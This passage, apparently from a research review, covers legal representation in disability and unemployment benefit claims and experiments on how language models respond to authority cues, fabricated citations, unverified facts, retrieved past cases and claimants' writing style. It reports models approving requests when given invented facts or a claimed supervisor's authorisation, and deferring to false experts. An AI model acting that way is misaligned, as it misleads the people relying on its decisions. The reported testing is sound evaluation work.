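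Of the claimants with an offer, 76% won, compared with 72% of the others. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −6 to +16 percentage points, or from −6 to +9 after adjusting for the claimants' characteristics. A small benefit is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely. The offer also delayed decisions, which came an average of 53 days after the first interview, compared with 37 days without an offer. The delay was smaller among claimants whom the state had first refused, who waited 46 days with an offer and 38 without. For those it had refused wrongly, the delay probably meant at least another week without income, although they received the arrears later.

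The lottery only decided who was offered representation, though, and about 39% of the people without an offer found help elsewhere. If nearly everyone who received an offer accepted it, the offer raised representation by about 60 percentage points. Dividing the difference in win rates, just under five points, by 0.6 implies that having a representative raised the win rate by about eight points. With 207 cases, that estimate is very uncertain, and Greiner and Pattanayak reached no firm conclusion about the effect of having a representative.

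The procedure also left a representative with less to do than in a disability claim. Before anyone appealed, a state official had contacted the worker and the employer and gathered the documents. At the hearing, the judge asked the first questions and accepted most documents without objection. The main issue was usually why the job had ended, which a worker can explain without medical knowledge. If the employer admitted dismissing the worker, the employer had to prove a good reason.

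The callers may also have been unusually capable or had unusually good cases. Among callers whom the state had first refused, 65% won without an offer from the bureau, compared with 47% of all Massachusetts claimants who appealed a refusal. Help they found elsewhere may explain some of that difference.

Neither the trial nor the SSDI study detected a change in final outcomes, but their findings on time differ. The SSDI representatives arrived before the first decision and could prevent an appeal, whereas the students arrived after the appeal had begun and needed time to prepare. The results suggest that a representative is most useful early, when nobody else has collected the evidence and the criteria are hard to understand.

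Trials in housing cases have also had mixed results. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012), in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, compared offers of full representation with more limited help for tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts housing court and found no significant difference in any important outcome. In a Massachusetts district court, however, the same researchers found that tenants offered full representation did better. The comparison groups also had some legal help, so neither trial shows what happens to people who have none.

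### Appeals in the UK

The best-known British estimate comes from *The Effectiveness of Representation at Tribunals* (1989), in which Hazel Genn and Yvette Genn found that a skilled representative raised the chance of winning a social security appeal from 30% to 48%. They adjusted for other differences between cases, but representation was not assigned at random. Greiner and Pattanayak distrust almost all non-randomised research on representation, and their objection applies here because busy advisers may well pick the appeals that look winnable. Benefits and tribunals have also changed a great deal since 1989, so the 18-point difference is better read as a sign that representation can matter than as a current estimate.

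Appeals also bring out new evidence, some of it spoken. DWP ministers have often attributed overturned PIP decisions to evidence that the department had not seen, including what claimants tell the tribunal in person. Denise could tell a panel that includes a doctor what happens when she tries to fasten a button, and the doctor could ask which fingers hurt. If an appeal succeeds because of answers like these, the first decision lacked a conversation with the claimant rather than a medical certificate. But a successful appeal does not prove that new evidence made the difference, because the tribunal may have weighed the old evidence differently.

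### The same dispute, written by lay people and lawyers

Studies of real claims cannot easily separate what a lawyer finds out from how she writes it up. An experiment in New Zealand came closer by giving lay people and lawyers the same dispute. When recruiting lawyers, the University of Otago (2019) explained that participants would conduct mock client interviews and then file claims in a mock online court modelled on a working Canadian one. Retired judges rated some of the claims without knowing who had written them.

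*Tighten, Cull and Focus* (Toy-Cronin et al., 2022) found that lay people's claims were weaker overall than lawyers'. Lay people were worse at reporting the legally important details and were confused about when a company was responsible. They sometimes included a relevant detail without making its purpose clear, which made the claim hard to follow. But some lay people wrote very good claims, and some lawyers wrote poor ones, including claims so complicated that they would have cost too much to pursue.

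The judges did not know who had written each claim, so they were responding to the text and not to a lawyer's name. A lawyer's letter can therefore help a benefits caseworker even if it contains only facts the claimant already knew. Denise might write that mornings are terrible. A lawyer would ask how long it takes her to dress, who helps and on how many days a week, because the criteria depend on those answers.

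The experiment concerned a civil dispute. A benefits form asks more specific questions than a blank claim does, so the difference in quality may be smaller in benefits applications, and better questions might reduce it further. Toy-Cronin and colleagues suggest that designers of online courts could build forms that help people explain their disputes. A benefits agency could do the same for its applicants without providing lawyers.

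### People who qualify but do not get through

Examiners refused 4.3% of the SSDI claims in the study for insufficient evidence, which comes to about 320,000 people. Nobody knows how many of them were eligible. Most of the non-responding families in the school meals survey qualified, but a disability is much harder to verify than a household's income.

Research on the closure of Social Security offices, where staff help people complete their applications, gives a better indication for disability benefits. In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found that after an office closed, the number of people receiving disability benefits in the surrounding area fell by 16%, while applications fell by only 10%. Because the number of recipients fell by more than the number of applications, the closures must have either deterred people with a better than average chance of an award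 or left applicants with weaker applications. The losses were greatest among people with moderately severe conditions and little education.

Other programmes have produced the opposite result. Hoynes and colleagues cite research on cash transfers in Indonesia and food assistance in the United States, where the effort of applying improved targeting by discouraging people with less need. Such effort is a fair test only if the people who most need the benefit can manage it. Travelling to an office may deter someone with little need for the money, but assembling two years of hospital records is hardest for someone too ill to organise them.

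### Four ways a representative can help

The most straightforward way for a representative to affect a decision is to find evidence. A representative can ask the hospital for Denise's report, follow up if it doesn't arrive, and notice that a page is missing. Any advantage this gives her over an equally ill person whose report nobody requested comes from unequal access to evidence, not from the decision-maker giving the evidence too much weight.

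A representative's file may still be incomplete. In 2015, after allegations that representatives were withholding unfavourable records, new US rules required disability claimants to submit all the evidence they knew of. A representative usually knows which records exist, so a gap in her file is more suspicious than the same gap in a file that Denise put together alone. A caseworker could therefore be wrong to trust the lawyer's file and doubt Denise's.

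Representatives also fit the evidence to the criteria. This probably produced much of the SSDI gain, since the increase was concentrated in awards for listed conditions, and the retired judges in New Zealand were responding to the same thing. It helps a decision maker see what is already true, which makes the decision more accurate for that claimant. But an equally eligible person who describes the same symptoms in ordinary words is still at a disadvantage unless somebody asks the right follow-up questions. AI writing tools may make this help cheaper, but they cannot carry out a physical examination.

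Lawyers' screening of claims is less visible. If lawyers accept only claims that are likely to succeed, having a lawyer is evidence of eligibility, even when the lawyer's letter contains nothing new. Suppose lawyers take on 30% of eligible claimants and 10% of ineligible ones. Having a lawyer then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a caseworker could reasonably count it in the claimant's favour. Not having one has a ratio of 70/90, or 0.78, so it should count only slightly against a claimant, and not at all in a town with no lawyers.

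The SSDI figures suggest that caseworkers should be wary of using even this signal. Representatives had good reason to select strong cases, yet their first-stage clients were more likely to have conditions that examiners tended to refuse. After the researchers adjusted for diagnosis and other recorded characteristics, claimants with a representative were less than one percentage point more likely to get a first-stage award. That difference includes any effect of the representatives' work. An examiner who assumed that a claim was strong because it carried a law firm's name would have given the name too much weight.

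The remaining possibility is that a lawyer's status alone affects the decision, which would be pure documentation privilege. A caseworker might read Denise's claim more carefully, or give her the benefit of the doubt, because a lawyer could complain or appeal. The SSDI results offer some evidence against a large effect of this kind. Deciding how far back pain limits someone's work takes a lot of judgement, so a lawyer's name should have been able to influence examiners in those cases, but those were the cases where having a representative made little difference. Examiners also refused more claims for insufficient evidence when a representative was involved, which is hard to explain if they were deferring to representatives. The researchers suspect that representatives stopped working on claims once the evidence proved disappointing.

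Neither finding rules out a smaller effect. The estimate for back pain is compatible with an increase of about 20 points, and examiners who follow a fixed sequence of steps may be less influenced by status than a caseworker with more discretion. Measuring the effect of status directly would require two files with the same facts, medical records and wording, only one of them on a law firm's letterhead.

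## How language models treat named authorities and missing documents

Isolating the effect of a lawyer's status is easier with a language model than with a caseworker, because a researcher could give the model Denise's file a thousand times with the law firm's letterhead and a thousand times without it. As of December 2026, however, no published experiment appears to have added or removed a lawyer's letter, a medical letter or a charity's support in a benefits, housing or asylum claim that a language model then read. The evidence is therefore indirect, drawn from exam questions, trivia, hospital notes and refund requests. It is much better for showing that models respond to a source's name than for estimating how much a benefits decision would change.

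The closest study design comes from criminal law. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) changed one fact at a time in 1,100 Chinese judgments and asked 16 models for a sentence. Some of the facts concerned procedure, such as the level of the court or whether it broadcast the trial online. They included these partly because human judges may see people without lawyers as less competent, and models might do the same. Procedural facts biased the sentences slightly more than facts about the crime and the people involved. But that result combines many kinds of procedural fact, so it does not estimate the effect of having a lawyer, and prison sentences are very different from benefits decisions.

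Other studies are closer in subject but vary different things. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) had two older GPT models choose between immigration cases that differed in features such as country of origin and profession. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) varies the stated cause of hardship in requests for help with rent, for example from a car accident to a repair the person had put off. The closest to Denise's claim is *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026), which concerns official assessments of whether a disabled person needs long-term help from someone else. As its title indicates, models repeated human assessors' reductionist bias and inconsistency. An assessment that reduces a disability to its diagnosis would favour claimants with a diagnosis on paper over those who can only describe what they cannot do.

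### The same answer from a student and a physician

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Each model answered each question once without help and eight more times with an added line in which someone endorsed either the right answer or a wrong one. The endorser had one of four levels of expertise, which ranged from first-year student to board-certified physician in medicine and from undergraduate to senior legal counsel in law. The endorser gave no reasons, so only the title could make one level more persuasive than another.

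Wrong answers generally misled the models more when they came from someone with a higher title. A small DeepSeek reasoning model answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly without help. Its score fell by two percentage points when a first-year student endorsed wrong answers and by 36 when a physician did, and the physician's endorsement also made it more confident. On law exam questions, Google's Gemma-3-12B fell from 46% to 31% after wrong answers from an undergraduate, and to 6% after wrong answers from senior counsel. However, a third-year law student misled Gemma slightly more than a law clerk did.

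Physicians are right about medicine more often than first-year students, so a model that does not know the answer should lean towards the physician's. When the physician endorsed the right answer, the DeepSeek model's score rose by 38 points. Unlike real experts, the experts in this test endorsed wrong answers as often as right ones, so the results show that titles influence models' answers but not how much of that influence is excessive.

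The method may also have exaggerated the effect. None of the models was a frontier model. The researchers took each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the options instead of letting it write, so even the reasoning models had little chance to reason before answering. On some tests, Qwen-2.5-14B scored higher with a wrong hint than with no hint, so its score without hints is a poor baseline.

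One test in *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) is closer to reviewing a benefits file because the model was given the evidence. Four models read a short passage and answered a yes-or-no question about it. The prompt also reported how a group of friends, experts or other language models had answered, and each group's answers were right half the time. When nine experts were wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer 37% of the time, compared with 16% for nine language models and about the same for friends. The models got about 11% of the questions wrong when no group's answer was reported, so wrong answers from experts raised the error rate by roughly 25 percentage points and those from the other groups raised it by about five.

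The models followed wrong experts more often on moral questions (64% of the time), where their unaided answers were also less reliable. Deciding how far arthritis limits someone's life also takes judgement, though it is not a moral question, and a file seldom settles it as clearly as a passage settles a reading question.

In a second experiment, Bajaj and Tiganj set one person's answer against one language model's. The four models tested changed only 4% to 7% of their answers to the reading questions, but 91% of those changes went towards the person's answer when the prompt called the person an expert, compared with 40% when it called them a friend. A neighbour who has watched Denise struggle with her coat every winter morning would count as a friend in this test, although she has seen more of the problem than most doctors.

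Models also deferred to a specialist when they had a patient's details. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* reports tests of five models on diagnostic cases. Suggesting a wrong diagnosis lowered accuracy in all five. When the researchers attributed the same diagnosis to a specialist, accuracy fell further, to 35.5%, and the odds of a model agreeing with it were 2.92 times as high as without the attribution. The drop varied considerably between models, and Gemini had one of the largest drops despite being the most accurate without any suggestion.

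### Verified records and private individuals

An official record may name no expert but can carry a label such as "verified". Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note that a verified source supported a wrong answer. In seven of the eight, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that the model had got right without it. Only Gemini-3.1-Pro showed no increase in wrong answers. The researchers also varied the note's wording for the five models whose internal workings they could inspect. A hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a verified source changed the most.

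The same wrong answer had less effect in most models when it came from the user, even though this user claimed to be an expert in the field. To find out why, Kumar and Chopra identified one pattern of internal activity associated with a source's endorsement and another associated with a user's, then removed each in turn. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 70 points and with wrong users by 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with wrong users by 42 points and with wrong sources by 11. Two other models behaved similarly.

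Developers increasingly train models not to agree with users' mistakes, and these results suggest that such training could leave their deference to records largely unchanged. In a benefits tool, that might widen the gap between the weight the model gives a claimant's statement and the weight it gives a database entry, if the model treats the claimant as a user. It may well not, because the caseworker would be the one typing, and Denise's questionnaire would be one document among several.

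That arrangement is closer to the one in *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), which includes private individuals as sources alongside institutions. The researchers showed 13 models pairs of conflicting records about invented people, buildings and organisations, so that no model could know the right answer. They attached sources to the records (a government agency, a newspaper, a named person or a social media account) and measured how far the answers shifted. All 13 models favoured a record with a source over one without. Eleven ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual, and government ranked first overall, followed by newspapers. An academic title helped a named person only slightly.

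This order makes sense for a date of birth, which a civil registry is more likely to have right than a stranger. It makes much less sense for the question of whether Denise can fasten a button, which she finds out every morning and no agency records. The experiment compared local newspapers with distant ones but did not otherwise vary how well placed a source was to know the fact. A benefits tool would constantly have to distinguish between sources on that basis.

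When Schuster and colleagues let the models answer that the conflict could not be resolved, most models still chose one record in most cases. One Qwen model answered that the conflict could not be resolved in 59% of cases when the records had no sources and 46% when they did. A caseworker who finds two conflicting records should find out more before choosing between them.

Repeating information from a less credible source could also reverse the models' preference for institutions. Further training reduced the repetition effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences. Some supporting letters largely repeat information already in the file. Suppose Denise's account appears in her questionnaire, in her lawyer's covering letter and in a charity's statement based on what she told it. The file then contains one observation three times, and the copies should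 not change the odds that she qualifies. If a model counts each copy as new evidence, it gives the represented claimant's account too much weight, which benefits her even if the lawyer's name has no influence.

### When a citation counts against a true claim

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) found that language models do not simply trust any claim that comes with a reference, so supporting documents may not always help. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, contains 110,282 claims about law, medicine, science and general knowledge. It pairs true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, and compares each of the four combinations with the same claim without a citation. Another language model marked the responses of seven models for factual errors, and its marks agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,500.

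Fabricated citations raised errors most on true claims, by 3 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. GPT 5.4 mini made errors on 18% of true claims without a citation and 37% with a fabricated one. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models. On false claims, fabricated citations reduced errors in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, raised them in three other models and had no clear effect in the seventh. The simplest explanation for the Llama, Haiku and GPT results is that a citation made these models more likely to reject a claim, whether or not it was true.

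Some of this suspicion may have been reasonable, because half of the citations came from a different field than the claims they accompanied. Benefits files contain such mismatches too. If Denise attached a letter from a clinic that had treated her for something else, a model might doubt an account it would otherwise have accepted. A claimant without an adviser is probably more likely to send the wrong letter.

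The prestige of the publication made almost no difference, which is surprising given the strong effect of professional titles. Perhaps a model distinguishes a physician from a student more readily than one journal from another. If the same is true of letterheads, a report from a famous teaching hospital would help Denise little more than one from a local clinic, and the large difference would be between having a report and having none. Legal claims were less sensitive to citations than other kinds of claims, but the benchmark tested exam-style legal statements, not letters from lawyers.

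### False advice in a hospital note

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a much larger test, using realistic medical paperwork, in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. The materials were real hospital discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short scenarios written by physicians, according to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the health system that led the research. The release gives the number of models as nine, but Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) and a later scholarly article, *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, both give it as 20.

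Overall, the models accepted about 32% of the fabricated information. They accepted almost 47% when it appeared in what looked like a hospital note, according to DZRH's *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*. They accepted 9% of the Reddit myths, according to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*. The GPT models were the least susceptible, while others accepted up to 63.6%.

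The false statements differed as well as their settings, so the gap between 47% and 9% can't be attributed to the hospital letterhead alone. Doctors and journalists have corrected the popular myths many times, and a model may have learned those corrections in training, but no such corrections exist for the lines that researchers invented and inserted into otherwise accurate discharge summaries. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same false statements in both settings.

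The result still matters for claimants because a hospital record can be wrong in either direction. If a discharge note mistakenly said Denise could dress herself, a model might accept it as readily as an accurate note in her favour. Persuasive wording helped false claims less than might be expected. ConsultantLive's *Mapping medical misinformation risks in the age of generative AI* reports that eight of ten rhetorical framings lowered the models' acceptance or left it unchanged.

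### Refund requests with one item missing

These experiments all concern a source that is present, but in *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined what models do when a required item is missing. They used a language model to draft 130 requests under the policies of retailers, insurers, banks and universities. Each request met every written criterion except one, because the organisation's verified records showed that something was missing, such as a receipt or the date of a hardship. The reviewing model had to apply the criteria to the verified records and could only approve or deny the request. It also saw a note from the customer, labelled as unverified. Two people not involved in the study checked a sample of the cases and agreed with the intended decision on all of them.

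The researchers then varied the customer's note. In some notes the customer argued from facts already on record, in some they appealed to emotion or insulted the reviewer, and in others they stated a new fact that would fill the gap if true. With reasoning off, adding an unverified fact raised the rate of wrong approvals by 5.7 to 22.1 percentage points. Arguments, appeals and insults added at most 3.1 points in any setting.

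| Model | Reasoning | Wrong approvals with a neutral note | Change with an unverified fact | Approvals when a fact followed a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | off | 14.4% | +19.8 points | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | on | 0.3% | +0.6 points | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | off | 5.6% | +5.7 points | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | on | 0% | +1.7 points | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | off | 0.5% | +8.9 points | 44.0% |
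| Claude Haiku 5.5 | on | 0% | +4.0 points | 22.4% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | off | 5.9% | +22.1 points | 80.3% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | on | 9.5% | +28.2 points | 95.3% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | on | 0% | 0 points | 0% |

The last column covers only requests that the model had already refused, and the researchers wrote a separate set of messages for it. Reasoning made three model families much harder to mislead but did not help Seed. With reasoning on, Seed also approved 42.1% of the requests when the note included a claim that a supervisor had already authorised them. GPT-6.1-Sol, the only frontier model in the study, made no wrong approvals.

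The timing of a statement also affected approval. The researchers sent an identical statement either as part of the request or as a separate message after a neutral acknowledgement. Six of seven model settings approved more often when the statement came separately, by up to 43 points, and a repeat of the experiment confirmed the difference in four of them. This may have been because a later message seems to update the records. When the prompt stated that somebody had rechecked the records and found no change, the gap became small and statistically uncertain in every setting but one.

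If benefits tools behaved similarly, people who came back with the right fact would have an advantage. Customers in the experiment who politely asked for reconsideration without adding a fact succeeded at most 1.9% of the time. A representative can see from a refusal which item was missing and address it, while a claimant who only knows that the answer was no may just ask again. With the weaker models, the person writing needed only to know that the document mattered, even if they didn't have it. The statements were invented, but the models could not tell them from true ones, so an honest claimant would presumably have got the same response.

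### A strict reviewer and an eligible applicant

When Yao and colleagues added one line to the verified record confirming the missing item, the models approved 86% to 100% of the requests. With reasoning on, Claude Haiku 5.5 approved 93%, compared with 3% when the customer stated the fact in a note with a new request.

GPT-6.1-Sol's clean record against false claims is ideal for a retailer, but a benefits authority would have more reason to worry. Some customers who say they have a receipt are telling the truth, and others owned the goods but never kept one. A model that applies the document rule strictly refuses both groups along with the liars. It would also refuse all 300 eligible people without letters in group B of the worked example. A test like this one can't count those refusals as errors, because nobody in it qualifies without the missing item. A developer who chose a model by its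 resistance to false claims could increase false denials without any change in the test results.

Much depends on how the developer words the criteria. Part of the PIP rules could become "cannot dress without help" or "has medical evidence of being unable to dress without help". Under the first version, Denise's questionnaire is evidence that the model should weigh. The second makes the document a condition of the award, so a model applying it strictly would refuse her whenever she applied without it. The second version would misstate UK law, which does not require corroboration, but it is easier to check, and DWP's stated preference for documents could lead a developer to choose it.

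The tendency to apply rules strictly may extend beyond refunds. *Judge AI* (2026) found language models more formalistic than human judges, meaning they kept closer to the letter of the law and gave less weight to the circumstances. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite danger, that a model is too easily persuaded, and tests it by having two advocates argue a legal case before a model acting as judge. A good decision-maker should be open to a compelling argument without being easily swayed, and where a question has one right answer, the quality of the advocacy should make no difference. A model swayed by advocacy in such cases would favour the claimant with the better lawyer. This is often the same claimant who has the fuller file and would benefit from an overly formalistic model.

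Guarding against false claims can also hurt people who have the required document. Yao and colleagues added an instruction to treat everything the customer writes as unverified and to decide only on the verified record. In three of the four model families, this cut approvals based on facts the customer sent after a refusal to 5.2% or less. But with the instruction, Haiku without reasoning approved 77% of requests whose records confirmed the missing item, down from 86%. When the confirmation arrived later as a message in the conversation, Haiku with reasoning approved 75%, down from 97%. Denise could likewise be refused even after a late hospital report reached her file.

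The instruction would also be a poor fit for benefits decisions, where a claimant's own statement counts as evidence. The models in the study had no way to ask for more information. A benefits tool could have a third option besides believing Denise or refusing her, such as referring the case to a caseworker with a question for her.

### Past decisions shown beside a new claim

A model can pick up earlier caseworkers' preference for documents without being trained on their decisions. Some systems retrieve the most similar past cases and give them to the model alongside the written rules. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects close calls. They used paraphrased versions of nine public policies. Eight were commercial policies on matters such as refunds and warranties, and the ninth was the US tax agency's policy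 on penalty relief.

For each of 65 borderline requests, the researchers wrote near-copies, changing a few details so that some clearly deserved approval and others refusal. They showed the model three near-copies at a time, each with a recorded decision. When they switched the recorded decisions from refusals to approvals without changing the facts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved 39.1 percentage points more of the borderline requests. Its approval rate rose under all nine policies. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also moved towards the recorded decisions, by 11 to 28 points, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no clear movement towards them.

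Instructions helped only partly. Warning DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 22 points, and telling it not to rely on them reduced it to 29. If earlier caseworkers refused most claims that lacked a specialist's report, the past cases most like the second Denise's would mostly be refusals. A model like DeepSeek would then lean towards refusing her too, although the rules don't require a report.

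The size of that pull would depend on how closely the past cases resembled hers. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect was only about six points, which could be chance. Real claims rarely have near-copies, but the effect did not require them. In another test, a keyword search chose past cases from a store with no near-copies of the request, and changing all the recorded decisions from refusals to approvals still raised DeepSeek's approvals by 25 points. The researchers had selected requests on which DeepSeek's decisions were inconsistent, so the effect would probably be smaller for clear-cut claims.

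The facts of past cases also mattered, but in the opposite direction. When the decisions were hidden, models approved a borderline request less often beside cases that deserved approval than beside cases that deserved refusal. The difference was between 13 and 41 points in the six Claude and GPT models, including those that had not followed the recorded decisions. A borderline request may look weak next to strong ones. In a benefits office, many of the strong cases would be well documented, so the second Denise could suffer by comparison with people who have the papers she lacks. This is a prediction, because the researchers varied the facts of the cases, not the documents behind them.

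Storing only correct decisions does not solve the problem. Without past cases, GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with human annotators on 95% of borderline requests. When a search supplied similar cases with their correct decisions, its agreement fell by 15 points, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell by 20.

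## How the wording of a claim changes what a model decides

Denise's account may also count for less because of how she writes it. A lawyer would start with the facts that match the criteria, leave out the rest and correct the spelling. Denise might describe a bad winter over two pages and mention, between her sister's visit and the broken boiler, that she has not dressed herself since October. A model might detect that fact in the lawyer's version but miss it in hers, even though her health is the same in both.

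Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that the standard tests of legal AI cannot detect this problem. The test questions present only the relevant facts, in order, which is work a lawyer would normally have done. High scores may therefore be a good guide to how a model serves people with lawyers but a poor one for everyone else.

### Buried facts, omissions and typing errors

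In a survey that Lou and Shin cite, US federal judges and court clerks said that filings from people without lawyers often were hard to read, left out important facts, or buried them in a long story. Language models have related weaknesses. A 2024 experiment found that models used information at the beginning or end of a long text much better than information in the middle. When a fact is missing, a model should ask for it or decline to answer, but a 2025 study found that training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining. If Denise doesn't mention that her husband fastens her clothes, a model may assume that she fastens them herself. Newer models may well handle both problems better.

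Lou and Shin ran a small experiment with 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law school exams. They tested three small, older OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. In one version, they added a typing error every two, three or four words by dropping a letter, swapping two letters or substituting a neighbouring key. In another, they put 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before the question and the same number after it. In a third, they scattered the scenery sentences between the sentences of the question. Accuracy generally fell and the models' ranking changed, but more typing errors did not always lower a model's score.

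Lou and Shin offer the experiment as a demonstration and draw no firm conclusions from it. With 100 questions, a fall of a few points could be chance. Few people make a typing error every four words, so that part of the test was probably too harsh. The scenery was probably too easy to ignore. They chose it as a best case because models find it harder to disregard text that is close to the subject, such as Denise's story about the boiler. The experiment also left every relevant fact in the question, so it did not test omissions.

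### Tone in medical triage

Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues compared models with clinicians who read the same text. They first reported, in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), that changes in a patient's gender or style of language altered the models' treatment recommendations more than the clinicians', even when the clinical content was the same.

In a follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite patients' descriptions in two ways. A "colourful" version was more emotional or colloquial, and an "uncertain" one added hedging or worry. Five models and a panel of ten physicians then decided whether each patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. The researchers took the majority view of three physicians on the original description as the right answer.

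GPT-4o was right on 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more than the physicians' 90.5%. The colourful tone lowered its accuracy by 10 percentage points, much more than it lowered the physicians'. Qwen2.5-32B lost 16 points. MedGemma-27B never lost more than four points, but it was the least accurate model on the original cases.

A more emotional description can also imply worse symptoms, which might justify a different recommendation. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where most physicians recommended the same thing for both versions. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and Qwen's by 13. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed, which was almost inevitable given how the researchers selected the cases.

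The errors did not consistently count against the more emotional patient. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the rewritten descriptions often increased this tendency. The study therefore suggests that tone could make a model's decision on a benefits claim less reliable, but it doesn't show whether a vivid account would help or hurt Denise. None of the five models was new when the study appeared in September 2026.

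### Benefit questions from different users

One experiment tested a chatbot's advice to the public about benefits, not decisions on claims. For *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) wrote 100 yes-or-no questions about 50 US government benefits. For each benefit, one question described a person who qualified and the other a person who did not. The questions contained all the facts needed for an answer, and eligibility did not depend on gender.

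To signal a user's identity, the researchers placed a real conversation between a person and a chatbot before each question. The conversations came from an existing collection of 8,011, whose 1,396 participants had also recorded details such as their gender, age and ethnicity. The wording of the question stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the answers had to come from the earlier conversation. The researchers tested two freely available models, Llama3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion), and recorded the probability that each would answer "yes" or "no".

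Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they were eligible than to tell men. This was the strongest and most consistent difference in the benefits questions, but it was small, at a few hundredths on the log-odds scale the researchers used. A difference of 0.05 would lower a 50% chance of the answer "eligible" to just under 49%. With thousands of conversations before every question, even a difference that small can be statistically significant.

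Kearney and colleagues measured whether the answers were consistent, not whether they were right. Half the questions described people who did not qualify, so some of the extra "not eligible" answers to women may have been correct, and the results don't give a rate of false denials. The models may also have responded to what people said, not just how they said it, because some people may have stated their gender and many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects.

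Dialect studies isolate the effect of wording by expressing the same content in different varieties of English, a method linguists call a matched guise. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that models judged both African American English and a Nigerian variety more negatively, but through different stereotypes. They associated African American English with words such as "shady" and "aggressive". The researchers warn that such associations could harm Nigerians who use AI-mediated housing services, but they did not measure housing decisions.

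Evidence on whether dialect changes a model's decisions is mixed. Kearney and colleagues cite an experiment in which models recommended harsher sentences for defendants whose tweets were in African American English. They also cite one that found no significant difference between dialects when models recommended universities and places to live.

### One complaint in 36 styles

The most thorough recent test, *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), used 1,000 complaints about banks and other financial companies from a public database kept by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, instructed to keep every fact, each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, each reflecting a different combination of age, type of area, level of education and social position. Those two models and Jev then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.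 Jev is a commercial model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing an answer.

All three systems slightly favored complaints written in the older, college-educated and higher-status styles. The largest gap in how often they awarded money was 0.47 percentage points, between GPT-4o-mini's decisions on the college and high-school styles. GPT-4o-mini awarded money in only 8.6% of cases, so this is a relative difference of about 5%. When Priest added 2,000 complaints from an earlier stage of the research, social position had a somewhat larger effect, but the gap was still below one percentage point.

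Individual decisions varied more than these averages suggest. Priest found that GPT-5-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 6.3% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did so 3.8% of the time. For 23% of the complaints, GPT-5-mini's decision about money varied across the 36 styles. Most of this variation had little to do with the social group that a style represented. For Jev, consistent style effects accounted for only about 1.6% of the variation within a complaint, and much of the rest depended on which model rewrote it. If a benefits tool behaved like this, Denise could lose because of an unlucky choice of words, whatever her education.

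Two other models compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals. One judged that 3.3% had changed an important fact, and the other judged that 11.7% had. But removing the suspect rewrites left 94% of GPT-4o-mini's disagreement in place, so altered facts explain little of it.

Changing the facts had a far greater effect than changing the style. Priest had GPT-4o-mini edit 200 complaints in two ways, either adding a documented error by the bank and a financial loss or recasting the problem as the customer's own mistake. GPT-4o-mini's rate of monetary awards differed by 91.5 percentage points between the two kinds of edit. Across the three systems, the facts had 49 to 387 times as much effect as the largest difference between styles. The edit added a fact and a document together, so the result doesn't isolate the document's effect.

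These results suggest that lawyers help clients a great deal by drawing out facts and only a little by improving grammar. Lay people in the New Zealand experiment reported the important details less well than lawyers did. Priest's rewrites could not reproduce this weakness because every version was supposed to contain the same details.

Priest also tried having GPT-4o-mini rewrite every complaint in one plain, polite style before the decision. This nearly eliminated GPT-4o-mini's education gap and kept its sensitivity to facts. But it reversed two of Jev's gaps, making Jev slightly less generous to the older and college-educated styles. It also did not make decisions on individual complaints detectably more consistent, perhaps because a standard rewrite is one more wording. None of the three systems was a frontier model, and larger models may be more consistent.

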